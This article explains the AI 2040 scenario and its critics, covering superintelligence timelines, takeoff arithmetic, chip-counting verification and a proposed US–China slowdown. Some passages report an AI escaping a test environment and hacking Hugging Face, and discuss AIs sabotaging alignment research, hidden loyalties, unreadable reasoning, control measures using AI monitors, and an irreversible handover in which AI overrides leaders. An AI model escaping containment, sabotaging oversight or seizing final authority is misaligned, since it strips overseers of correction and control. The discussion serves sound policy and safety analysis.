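# Will superintelligence arrive by about 2040, and do the forecasts underrate human coordination?

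## What the AI 2040 scenario says and what its critics dispute

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy proposal in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, published it on 9 July 2026. The project expects companies to build superintelligence around 2030 if governments let them. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Critics have attacked the early date as much as the diplomacy. Some say the project underrates human coordination, while others say the opposite.

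Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It would, for example, design better chips than the best engineers and run a laboratory better than the best biologists. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they supply. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes data centres the size of small cities that draw the output of whole power plants. Alexander is a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author.

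In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Suppose a model finds a way to train its successor with half the chips. The company can use the other half to run more copies of the successor, which look for ways to reduce the number of chips further.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. In AI 2040's version of an unrestrained race, takeoff lasts about a year. AI takes over coding in early 2030, when research on AI software runs at five times today's speed, and by early 2031 that research runs at ten thousand times today's speed. These figures come from *What Is AI 2040?* (Ryuta Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary that he wrote with AI help and later corrected against the original.

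Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, governments and households. A program that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist may still change nothing until hospitals buy it, insurers accept it and doctors change how they work. Takeoff needs very little diffusion, because it could start and finish inside one company before hospitals adopt the technology.

### The authors, and the kind of document they wrote

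*AI 2040* has six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, gets most of the press coverage. But according to Hamamoto, Larsen started *AI 2040* and had the final say on its content. The AI Futures Project lists him as lead author and describes the work as a recommendation to American policymakers.

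Four of the six had already worked together on a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), which described how AI might automate its own research within two years. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity loses control, and another in which the leading project slows down. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* at the new scenario. *AI 2027* disclaimed any advice and stated its goal as "predictive accuracy". *AI 2040* is a proposal, made after readers complained that a team so alarmed ought to offer one.

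AI 2040 is a slightly awkward document because it both recommends that governments carry out Plan A and predicts what the plan would cause, from economic growth to progress in safety research. It doesn't claim that anyone will carry out the plan. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors estimated the chance of Plan A happening, with answers ranging from 3 to 15 percent.

"This will never happen" is a weaker objection than it sounds, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors nearly agree. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that will probably not listen. A stronger objection would dispute what follows if the United States does choose wisely. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes wise American choices but requires everyone else to behave believably, which includes cheating when that benefits them. AI 2040 therefore has to argue that China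 would act as the story describes. It argues that Beijing has its own fears about social disruption and loss of control, and that an enforced tie would suit a country that is currently behind.

AI 2040 is a policy paper written as fiction, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". It argues that most AI policy proposals break down when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible account of their success, so it puts its own proposal through that exercise. The exercise can expose a missing step, but it can't show that a plan with every step filled in is likely, and vivid detail may well make the plan seem likelier than it is.

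### Three dates that readers confuse

The years in the titles AI 2027 and AI 2040 refer to different things, so the thirteen-year gap between them does not mean that a single forecast slipped.

In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates the work of building better AI in 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of that year. When the writing began, Kokotajlo thought there was a roughly even chance that progress would be that fast or faster. By the time the team finished, his median for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do broadly what people can do) had moved to 2028. Hamamoto gives a range of 2031 to 2035 for the medians of Kokotajlo's co-authors.

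The default date in *AI 2040* is 2030, which was Larsen's estimate when he began the new scenario. Kokotajlo thinks events will probably move somewhat faster. The AI Futures Project gives 2030 as the year of superintelligence, but in the scenario's racing branch, AI dominates top experts in late 2030 and becomes what the scenario calls artificial superintelligence in early 2031. "Around 2030" covers both. Compared like for like, the two scenarios' dates therefore differ by three years, though they are different people's guesses.

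In AI 2040, governments strike a deal in 2029, let AI improve under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume development in 2040. The 2040 date depends on that deal and is not an estimate of when superintelligence becomes possible. Without the deal, AI 2040 puts superintelligence at about 2030, so someone who expects it in 2040 without a deal disagrees with the scenario's forecast.

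### Five paths from 2029

The story forks after an American presidential election in 2028 that turns on AI. The authors sketch five things the new administration might do:

- Plan A, the verified slowdown: the United States and China slow down together and check each other's compliance.
- Plan B, sabotage of China: the United States damages Chinese AI projects, by hacking or by force, and spends the time it gains on safety.
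- Plan C, spending the lead: the leading American company uses up part of its head start on safety work, without a deal.
- Plan D, the race: companies go at nearly full speed and devote a small share of their resources, at least 1 percent, to safety.
- Plan S, the indefinite halt: governments stop the development of more capable AI for at least a few years.

Plan D is the default path, and all five authors who gave odds rate it the most likely. Their estimates range from 25 to 50 percent, and most are below 50.

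### Which parts do the authors want?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the drafts, objects to the scenario's genre, which he calls an "optimistic forecast". According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo thinks readers of such a forecast will find it hard to distinguish what the authors are aiming for from what they included for realism. Many other readers told Mowshowitz they had the same trouble.

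AI 2040 can present recommendations, forecasts, political concessions and storytelling choices within a few pages of one another and in the same tone, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the scenario, by 2032 every American adult receives $45,000 a year from fees on computing and robots, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. Its writers don't recommend this gap or think it fair, and they flag it as a concession to political reality. The 50 percent growth in a single year that pays for the dividend is a prediction from their own economic model. Alexander says the rush to superintelligence directly after 2040 is there for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs of that year asked for time until 2100 to be sure of their safety, he would give it to them.

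Ngo's main worry is the ending, in which people hand a great deal of control to AI systems in 2040. He would prefer a slower handover. He also advised removing the dates, because he thinks the details are the valuable part and most people will remember only the year.

According to Mowshowitz, Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The authors evidently took Ngo's criticism well, since *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a much sharper reply to another critic, lists it as constructive. Mowshowitz adds in their defence that any story has to pick one path out of many, and that people would have ridiculed a plan without dates.

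The supplement settles the matter for readers who open it, but it does little for a policymaker who hears only that some experts recommend handing power to AI by 2040. Mowshowitz also says that the authors would prefer a slower handover than the one they wrote. If so, they would postpone the event that gives the scenario its title date if they could, and Ngo has identified a problem that a label in a supplement can't fix.

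### Too little restraint, or too much agreement

Some critics think Plan D, the default in AI 2040, underrates human coordination by assuming too little restraint. In Plan D, companies race, governments watch, and nobody intervenes until it is too late. The critics reply that real societies contain many obstacles to such a race. Ngo expects disruptions other than a contest with China to shape what governments do, and doubts that "race" is the right word for what is coming. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues that companies have a reason to make AI controllable because customers want AI that does as they ask. He expects safety to keep improving along with capability, as it has so far.

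Some critics say that Plan A, the recommended path, overrates human coordination. They argue that it assumes too much agreement, both between two governments that distrust each other and among the voters who would have to live with the consequences. The plan calls for China to build data centres in Canada, where the United States could seize them if the deal broke down. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the technology roughly plausible but cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing that.

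The word "coordination" has two meanings in this dispute. Corbitt doubts negotiated limits, meaning restraint that rivals agree on, such as a treaty or a joint pause. One example is the New START nuclear arms treaty, whose limits Russia and the United States kept for years before it was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Tabarrok trusts in dispersed adjustment, meaning restraint and adaptation by many separate institutions with no common plan. For example, a court might make a company pay for harm its software did, an insurer might raise the company's premiums, and a school board might cancel a contract. Together, these decisions could slow AI in some uses without any agreement to slow it.

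A critic can consistently expect insurers and school boards to adjust while doubting that a treaty is possible, but the two objections have different consequences. If dispersed adjustment is strong enough, the problem Plan A is meant to solve won't arise. If negotiated limits are out of reach, the problem is as bad as AI 2040 describes and its preferred remedy is unavailable. Showing only that Washington and Beijing will never agree is therefore no reason to worry less.

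The two kinds of restraint are not entirely separate. Hamamoto notes that in August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and expand to an international agreement, which reverses the order in its own scenario. Rules that countries adopt separately could become the basis for a treaty. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, would presumably still object, because he thinks the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replies that the exact opposite is true.

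Other critics are less concerned with whether the deal is possible than with the concentrated control they fear it would create, in which a state, company, small group or AI system holds power that others can no longer check. Ramez Naam grants that AI 2040 is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its actual proposals profoundly authoritarian. AI 2040 itself warns that, on the default path, a chief executive or president with obedient superintelligence would be sorely tempted to become a dictator. Both sides oppose concentrated control but disagree about which path leads to it.

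Many critics don't address the treaty because they reject the scenario's premise. Mowshowitz calls the view that superintelligence is not coming soon the loudest objection and in some ways the best, and he says that anyone who holds it should oppose Plan A outright. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also sees two camps with incompatible ideas of how fast AI is moving. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to start, and he attributes the disagreement to whether superintelligence would be anything close to omnipotent.

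## The case that superintelligence comes soon unless governments act

The AI Futures Project's case for an early date has two premises. The first is that AI will soon do the research that improves AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that companies and countries compete too closely for any of them to hold back alone.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The argument begins with programming because researchers at AI companies spend much of their time on code that cleans data, trains a model or tests whether a change helped. The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the mathematical model behind the group's forecasts, is an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. A later version of the model counts this milestone as reached when the company would rather fire its human software engineers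 than give up AI for coding.

An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones to run. This skill, known as research taste, includes choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If a company has enough chips for a hundred large experiments a month, it gains much more from someone who picks a better hundred than from programmers who could write a thousand. The next milestone is AI whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers.

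From there AI improves itself. It passes a milestone called top-human-expert-dominating AI (here "top-expert AI"), which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to superintelligence as defined earlier. In the model, "superintelligence" means something stronger, AI that leads the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional.

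The last step is the least secure. A system that is good at AI research isn't necessarily good at surgery or diplomacy, and the authors describe their conversion from one skill to the other as very rough. Kokotajlo acknowledges that current systems don't keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. But he thinks AI research may not require either ability. In his view, scaled-up versions of today's systems could automate most of the research, and the faster research would then find the missing methods. This is reasonable if research can speed up before those methods are found. If AI systems need on-the-job learning to do the research, humans will have to invent it before the speedup can happen.

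### How the model turns inputs into dates

The model starts from the leading company's compute and human researchers, with a projection of how fast each will grow. Compute and researchers both help improve the software. The model combines better software and more compute into one quantity, effective compute, which is roughly the compute a company would need to build an equally capable AI with older methods. As effective compute rises, AI gets better at coding and research, so it contributes more to the next improvement.

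Many of the quantities in the model are uncertain, so the forecasters choose a range for each, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and look at the spread of dates. They acknowledge that only some of the ranges are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The hardest thing to guess is how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The December 2025 version relied on time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo says he doesn't know what horizon would be enough, perhaps a month at 80 percent success or perhaps a hundred years.

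The forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, and says that changing the one for this assumption could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The model therefore can't settle an argument between people who disagree about that parameter.

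In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that depends less on it. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 once the automated coder arrives. On those estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

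The calculation is simple enough for a sceptic to redo with a lower uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, because a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2 and METR thinks these figures are too low. Using 1.04 and keeping his other estimates moves the result only to spring 2030.

The doubling time rests on weaker evidence. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among especially heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may reflect the change of measure. Employees of an AI company probably also overrate their tools, as the authors say. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression is that uplift grows more slowly.

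A further method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect once it has an automated coder. All three methods give similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods are less independent than their agreement suggests, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift sum before he set his own. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

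### When a feedback loop runs away

Takeoff starts with the automated coder. How fast AI improves after that depends on whether better AI finds each improvement in less time than the one before, even though the remaining improvements are harder to find.

A stripped-down formula illustrates the mechanism. It is much simpler than the AI Futures Model and forecasts nothing. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and E the total research effort that anyone has ever put into it, and suppose that

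S = E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling all past research effort makes software four times as efficient if r = 2, but only 1.6 times as efficient if r = 0.7. If AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S.

To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI that supplies the effort is twice as productive after each doubling, which halves the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The last column below assumes, only as an example, that the first doubling takes six months.

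| r | New effort, relative to the previous doubling | Time, relative to the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | about 20 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | about 27 years |

At r = 2 the doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, then 3, then 2.1, and so on, and their total never exceeds about 20.5 months. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely good software in under two years, which is impossible. In practice the loop would run until it hit something the formula leaves out, such as a physical limit on software efficiency. This acceleration is what people mean by a runaway, and it happens whenever r is above 1. Below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last and their total time has no ceiling.

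The formula also leaves out the experiments that AI researchers have to run on chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats software progress as the product of two inputs, thinking and experiments, and holds the compute for experiments constant. If the simple formula gives the two inputs equal weight and the supply of chips is fixed, making the AI twice as productive speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41. At r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort, so it takes exactly as long as the last. Growth is then steady instead of accelerating, and at any lower r each doubling would take longer than the one before.

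Experiments can also take a fixed amount of time. If every doubling requires a two-month training run, no doubling can be faster than that, however clever the researchers are. Ten doublings at r = 2 would take about 27 months in the example. The August version of the AI Futures Model includes such a delay because a company has to train a model again before it benefits from a better algorithm. The forecasters thought of the delay while researching AI 2040 and its supplement on takeoff, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets them estimate how takeoff would change if a government cut AI developers' compute.

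### Diminishing returns and growing hardware

Ramez Naam also argues that a runaway driven by software alone is unlikely because research runs into diminishing returns. He thinks the formula's r is probably too low for a runaway once one counts everything that slows research down.

The AI Futures Project has moved a long way towards his view. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which accompanied AI 2027, centred on an intelligence explosion driven by using existing compute more efficiently. With its median settings, each doubling of the speed of AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 2 in the simple formula. The project's December 2025 model includes a similar measure of how doubling times would change once AI does all the research, if progress came from better research taste alone, with no extra chips or coding. In the median case, each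 doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

The change came mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. The authors remain very uncertain about this estimate. In 38 percent of their simulations the doublings do get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. So they consider a runaway from research taste alone a serious possibility, but no longer the median case.

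They reply to Naam that takeoff doesn't have to come from software alone, because the supply of chips grows too. More chips mean more experiments and more copies of the AI researchers. Suppose, in the simple formula, that chips double every year and that doubling the chips doubles the research. At r = 0.7, software progress then holds a steady pace instead of slowing to a crawl. Software efficiency doubles about every five months for as long as chips keep doubling every year. That growth rate wouldn't keep rising, but it would still make software about a thousand times as efficient in a little over four years.

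AI could also speed up the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software loop from other loops in AI development for this reason. The AI Futures Model includes growing compute but leaves out AI that designs better chips or automates their production, so the forecasters adjust for those effects by hand. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 43 percent chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence, in the model's strong sense, within three years. He raised it to 60 percent, mainly to account for AI's effects on chip design and production.

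Naam's objection still weakens this case somewhat. Factories and power plants take longer to build than programs take to write, so a takeoff that needs them gives outsiders more time to notice and respond. AI 2040's racing branch goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland, one of its authors, put the chance of a takeoff that takes less than a year at 30 percent, so the scenario's default takeoff is faster than he considered likely.

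### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for top-expert AI, issued through January 2026. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that such AI will exist.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
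| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | no change recorded | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no change recorded |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | automated coder about 18 months sooner | a similar shift |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | around 2032, inferred |

The August figure for Kokotajlo comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, which quoted the forecast page. Lifland's figure is an inference from an author's remark that the gap between their forecasts, which was three years in April 2025 and four in January 2026, has stayed about the same.

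During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later. Lifland did so in July, after correcting errors in the AI 2027 timelines model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He did so again in November, after early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved his in August after a conversation with Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027.

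The new model itself, run with Lifland's median settings, put full coding automation about five years later than its predecessor had. The AI Futures Project accounts for the five years as follows:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much the AI of the intervening years would contribute.
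- About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting experiment compute as an input at all.
- About one year came from other changes to the settings, mostly about time horizons.

Most of this comes from fixing mistakes, and the authors say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. That should lower our confidence in the model that accompanied AI 2027. It's also a reason to expect more mistakes in the current model. Lifland expects them too, and he adds time to the model's date for the automated coder to allow for errors nobody has found yet.

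In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In December he had written that private information pointed to shorter timelines and that he expected to shorten his own within a few months. A forecaster who knows which way he will revise his forecast should normally have revised it already. The August change was smaller and came with the new uplift and revenue methods. The project also compared AI 2027 with events and found that progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story.

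Kokotajlo's median has thus gone from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to late 2028. Newspapers covered only the move to 2030. Several reported in January that he had postponed his forecast from 2027, but 2027 was the year in the scenario, not his median. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland says that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. A forecaster's median can be later than the year they consider most likely, because so many later years remain possible. The articles compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

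The ranges around the medians are also very wide. In December 2025 Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085. Kokotajlo put the chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050 at 6 percent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked on the same model for over a year and still disagree, partly about how quickly AI will acquire research taste. On the model's scale for this, Kokotajlo's median is 3 and Lifland's is 2.3, even after Lifland raised his in August because of an unpublished evaluation. Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time that month, is in between at 2.69. He also thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

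A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August revision, pointed out that the forecasts had not converged even though Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away. An author conceded that this was somewhat concerning, and the writer of another reply admitted to increasing "angst" about it. If three people who share a model and talk constantly can't agree to within three years, an outsider shouldn't put much weight on any one of their dates.

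Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were vague on this point, and some of the authors assumed this while their documents implied the opposite. The medians therefore exclude any delay from new laws or from companies choosing to slow down. The authors' other premise is that such voluntary slowdowns are unlikely to last.

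### Why no company or country would stop alone

Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his August 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he expects progress to be too fast and the systems' work too complex for anyone to follow. He cites the escape of OpenAI's AI from a test environment, after which it hacked another company, Hugging Face. Competition gives even company heads who share his fear a reason to continue.

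Suppose the head of the leading company wants to pause for a year to work on safety, and the nearest rival is three months behind. The rival catches up after three months and is nine months ahead by the end of the year. The pause has delayed the world's most advanced AI by three months, and a less cautious company now builds it. The rival's chief executive faces the same choice, with another company close behind. Even if all of them want everyone to slow down, none of them wants to go first.

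A fast takeoff makes this worse. In the earlier example with r = 2, if two companies start the loop six months apart, the leader's software is twice as good when the second company starts. A year later, it is nearly twelve times as good as the follower's, because the same six months now contain several doublings. At r = 0.7, the advantage shrinks over that year from a factor of 2 to about 1.5. The premise about competition therefore depends partly on the premise about speed. If diminishing returns keep the loop slow, a company that pauses for a few months can catch up later, so it loses much less by pausing.

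A leader can also pause only as long as its lead lasts. This is the weakness of Plan C, in which the top American company uses its lead to work on safety. That lead is probably short. Kokotajlo doesn't expect any real company to get as far ahead as OpenBrain, the fictional front-runner in AI 2027. The August update puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones.

A government can solve the problem among its own companies by passing a law that binds all of them, so that none falls behind by complying. Such a law might even be enough if "race" is the wrong word for what is coming, as Ngo suspects. In AI 2040 it isn't enough, because Congress can't bind companies in China. China has perhaps 12 percent of the world's AI compute, so it would probably need more than seven months to overtake the United States if the United States stopped AI development. But AI 2040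 proposes a delay of ten years. The United States could wait that long only if China agreed to stop as well, which is the scenario's Plan A, or if someone stopped China by force, which is Plan B.

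## How the proposed slowdown would work, and its rivals

Larsen told Axios that the development of superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Neither the US nor China would slow down for that long on the other's promise alone, so he and his co-authors propose to count the world's AI chips and put nearly all of them where the other side can inspect them.

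The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why chips are a good thing to regulate. Training advanced AI requires a great deal of compute, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments can also withhold chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Only a handful of factories make AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China.

### Counting the chips

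In the scenario, the count begins in 2029. It is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases, and chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales. Analysts from many countries then compare the lists. If a factory reports selling 50,000 chips to a cloud company that declares only 40,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 10,000. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power.

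Tracing fails for about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners scrapped the chips. Analysts find half of these chips by spotting data centres in satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

All new training stops for about six months during the count. Companies can keep running their existing models, while each side fits the other's data centres with devices that detect training. The rule is crude, but inspectors can check "no training" far more easily than "no dangerous training". By the end of the year most of the world has joined the arrangement, which the scenario calls the Consortium.

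The devices don't exist yet in the form the plan needs. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on them, thinks they would take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, a little more cautiously, that verifying rules for data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It describes one scheme that combines simple monitoring hardware in each data centre with a shared facility that both sides have checked. That facility could test whether a company obeyed the rules without exposing its private data. A government that wanted this system ready by 2029 would have to start work long before it had a treaty.

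### What could a secret project do with the missing chips?

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent for a secret project. In the scenario itself, which is slightly more optimistic, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that training a dangerous AI would take three months on all the world's chips. A secret project with 1.5 percent of those chips would need 200 months, or almost 17 years.

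Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that the project adopts each improvement as it appears. Its chips do about 11 percent of the job in the first year and 33 percent in the second, and they finish the rest in a little over eight months. If g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, the number of years T satisfies

0.015 × (g^T − 1) / ln g = 0.25

where 0.25 is the three months, written as a fraction of a year.

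| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time the secret project needs |
|---|---|
| none | 16 years 8 months |
| 10 percent | 10 years |
| 50 percent | 5 years |
| doubling | 3 years 8 months |
| tripling | 2 years 8 months |

Better inspections alone don't help much. If inspectors found five sixths of the missing chips, the project would still have 0.25 percent of the world's compute, and with algorithms tripling in efficiency every year, it would finish in four years and three months. Plan A therefore restrains algorithms as well as chips.

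The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In its illustration, a project with 1.5 percent of the chips takes that long only if its algorithms improve by less than 10 percent a year. The scenario's story of a covert Chinese project is more favourable to the inspectors, because the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million worldwide, or 0.25 percent. It would need more than a decade even if its algorithms improved by up to about 40 percent a year.

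The authors' model is more detailed than this sum, since a secret project would have to do research as well as a training run. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate, given as an 80 percent range, that China could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's compute when the deal begins. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The authors say that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

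The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a radically better algorithm that needs few chips. When a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* raised the possibility of a brain-like design, someone defended the model by replying that such leaps have been rare. That is a reasonable starting point, but a single exception would be enough to make inspections fail. Alexander expects that ordinary progress will eventually let a university's computers train a dangerous AI, at which point no inspection regime could work.

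### Four principles for the 2030s

In 2030 the Consortium lets training resume under four principles:

- Buy time: governments slow development whenever they need to in order to be highly confident that it is safe.
- Total research transparency: companies publish almost all their AI research, while people's use of the models stays private.
- Broad diffusion: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group has the best AI to itself.
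- Reversibility: companies improve AI mainly through bigger training runs and not through better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an idea.

Transparency makes the problem of secret projects worse. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects under its preferred rules, compared with about 14 percent if researchers had to live and work inside sealed data centres. The group accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it thinks outside experts can't correct bad regulation without seeing the research. Its main protection against leaks is to have companies develop fewer new algorithms.

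### Publishing almost all the research

The plan separates research data centres, where companies train new models, from inference data centres, which only run approved models for customers. Anyone can buy time in a research data centre and run the same experiments as a company's own staff. But nobody can take out, or even look at, the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

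To protect the weights, the proposal would limit everything leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second. Alexander says smuggling a model out at that rate would take decades, but this is true only of enormous models. About 950 terabytes could leave in thirty years, and a two-terabyte model would be out in under a month if nobody noticed. The proposal's second safeguard is to publish a copy of everything that leaves.

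Publication would also weaken one reason to race. Many AI researchers find it useful that today's models write out their reasoning in readable language. A company may still want to develop models that reason in signals no human can read, since a rival might do so first and gain an advantage. The company would have much less to gain if rivals could see and copy the work immediately. Training a hidden loyalty into a model would also be harder, because outsiders could follow every step.

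Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, after months of trying to assess AI companies without it. For METR's report on the risk of losing control of AI, she and her colleagues had to justify in advance every piece of information they wanted to publish. They couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

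Cotra argues that if companies published their research, outsiders could find problems they hadn't known to ask about, and researchers at rival companies would have the skill and motive to report violations. She doubts that governments will achieve this much openness, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and her job is to build one.

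The authors admit that publication could discourage some safety research, since a company might avoid tests whose results could embarrass it. Publication is also hard to reconcile with their fourth principle, because a government that regrets the policy after two years can stop further publication, but its rivals will keep what they have already read.

### Up to the level of top experts, then a pause

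Under the proposal, existing companies keep training and selling AI from 2030 to 2035, but its capability must stay below a limit that the United States and China raise together. By 2035 AI matches or surpasses top human experts in every field, and governments stop raising the limit.

They stop there because they don't yet need to trust the AI. According to Alexander, safety at this level depends mainly on control, or keeping AI systems where they can do little harm even if they try. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Guards search people for storage devices as they leave the data centre, and other teams constantly try to break the security. Alexander thinks these measures could contain a system as clever as the best humans but wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

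Researchers then use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. The obvious risk is that an AI with bad goals could sabotage the research meant to correct them. Under the plan, researchers address this by using early, closely watched work from the AIs to make them more trustworthy, and then giving them more of the research. In the story, this has succeeded by 2040.

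The handover follows in 2040. Alexander describes it as giving AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. If a president ordered a nuclear launch during a coup, the AI would refuse. Regulators also relax the limits on development. By design, the handover cannot be reversed, because people entrust so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it all down.

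Alexander argues against waiting longer because the deal might collapse, as arms control treaties have, or the secret project might succeed. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, also continue while the world waits for AI that could help prevent them. Given these risks, he thinks the delay could reasonably last decades but not centuries.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

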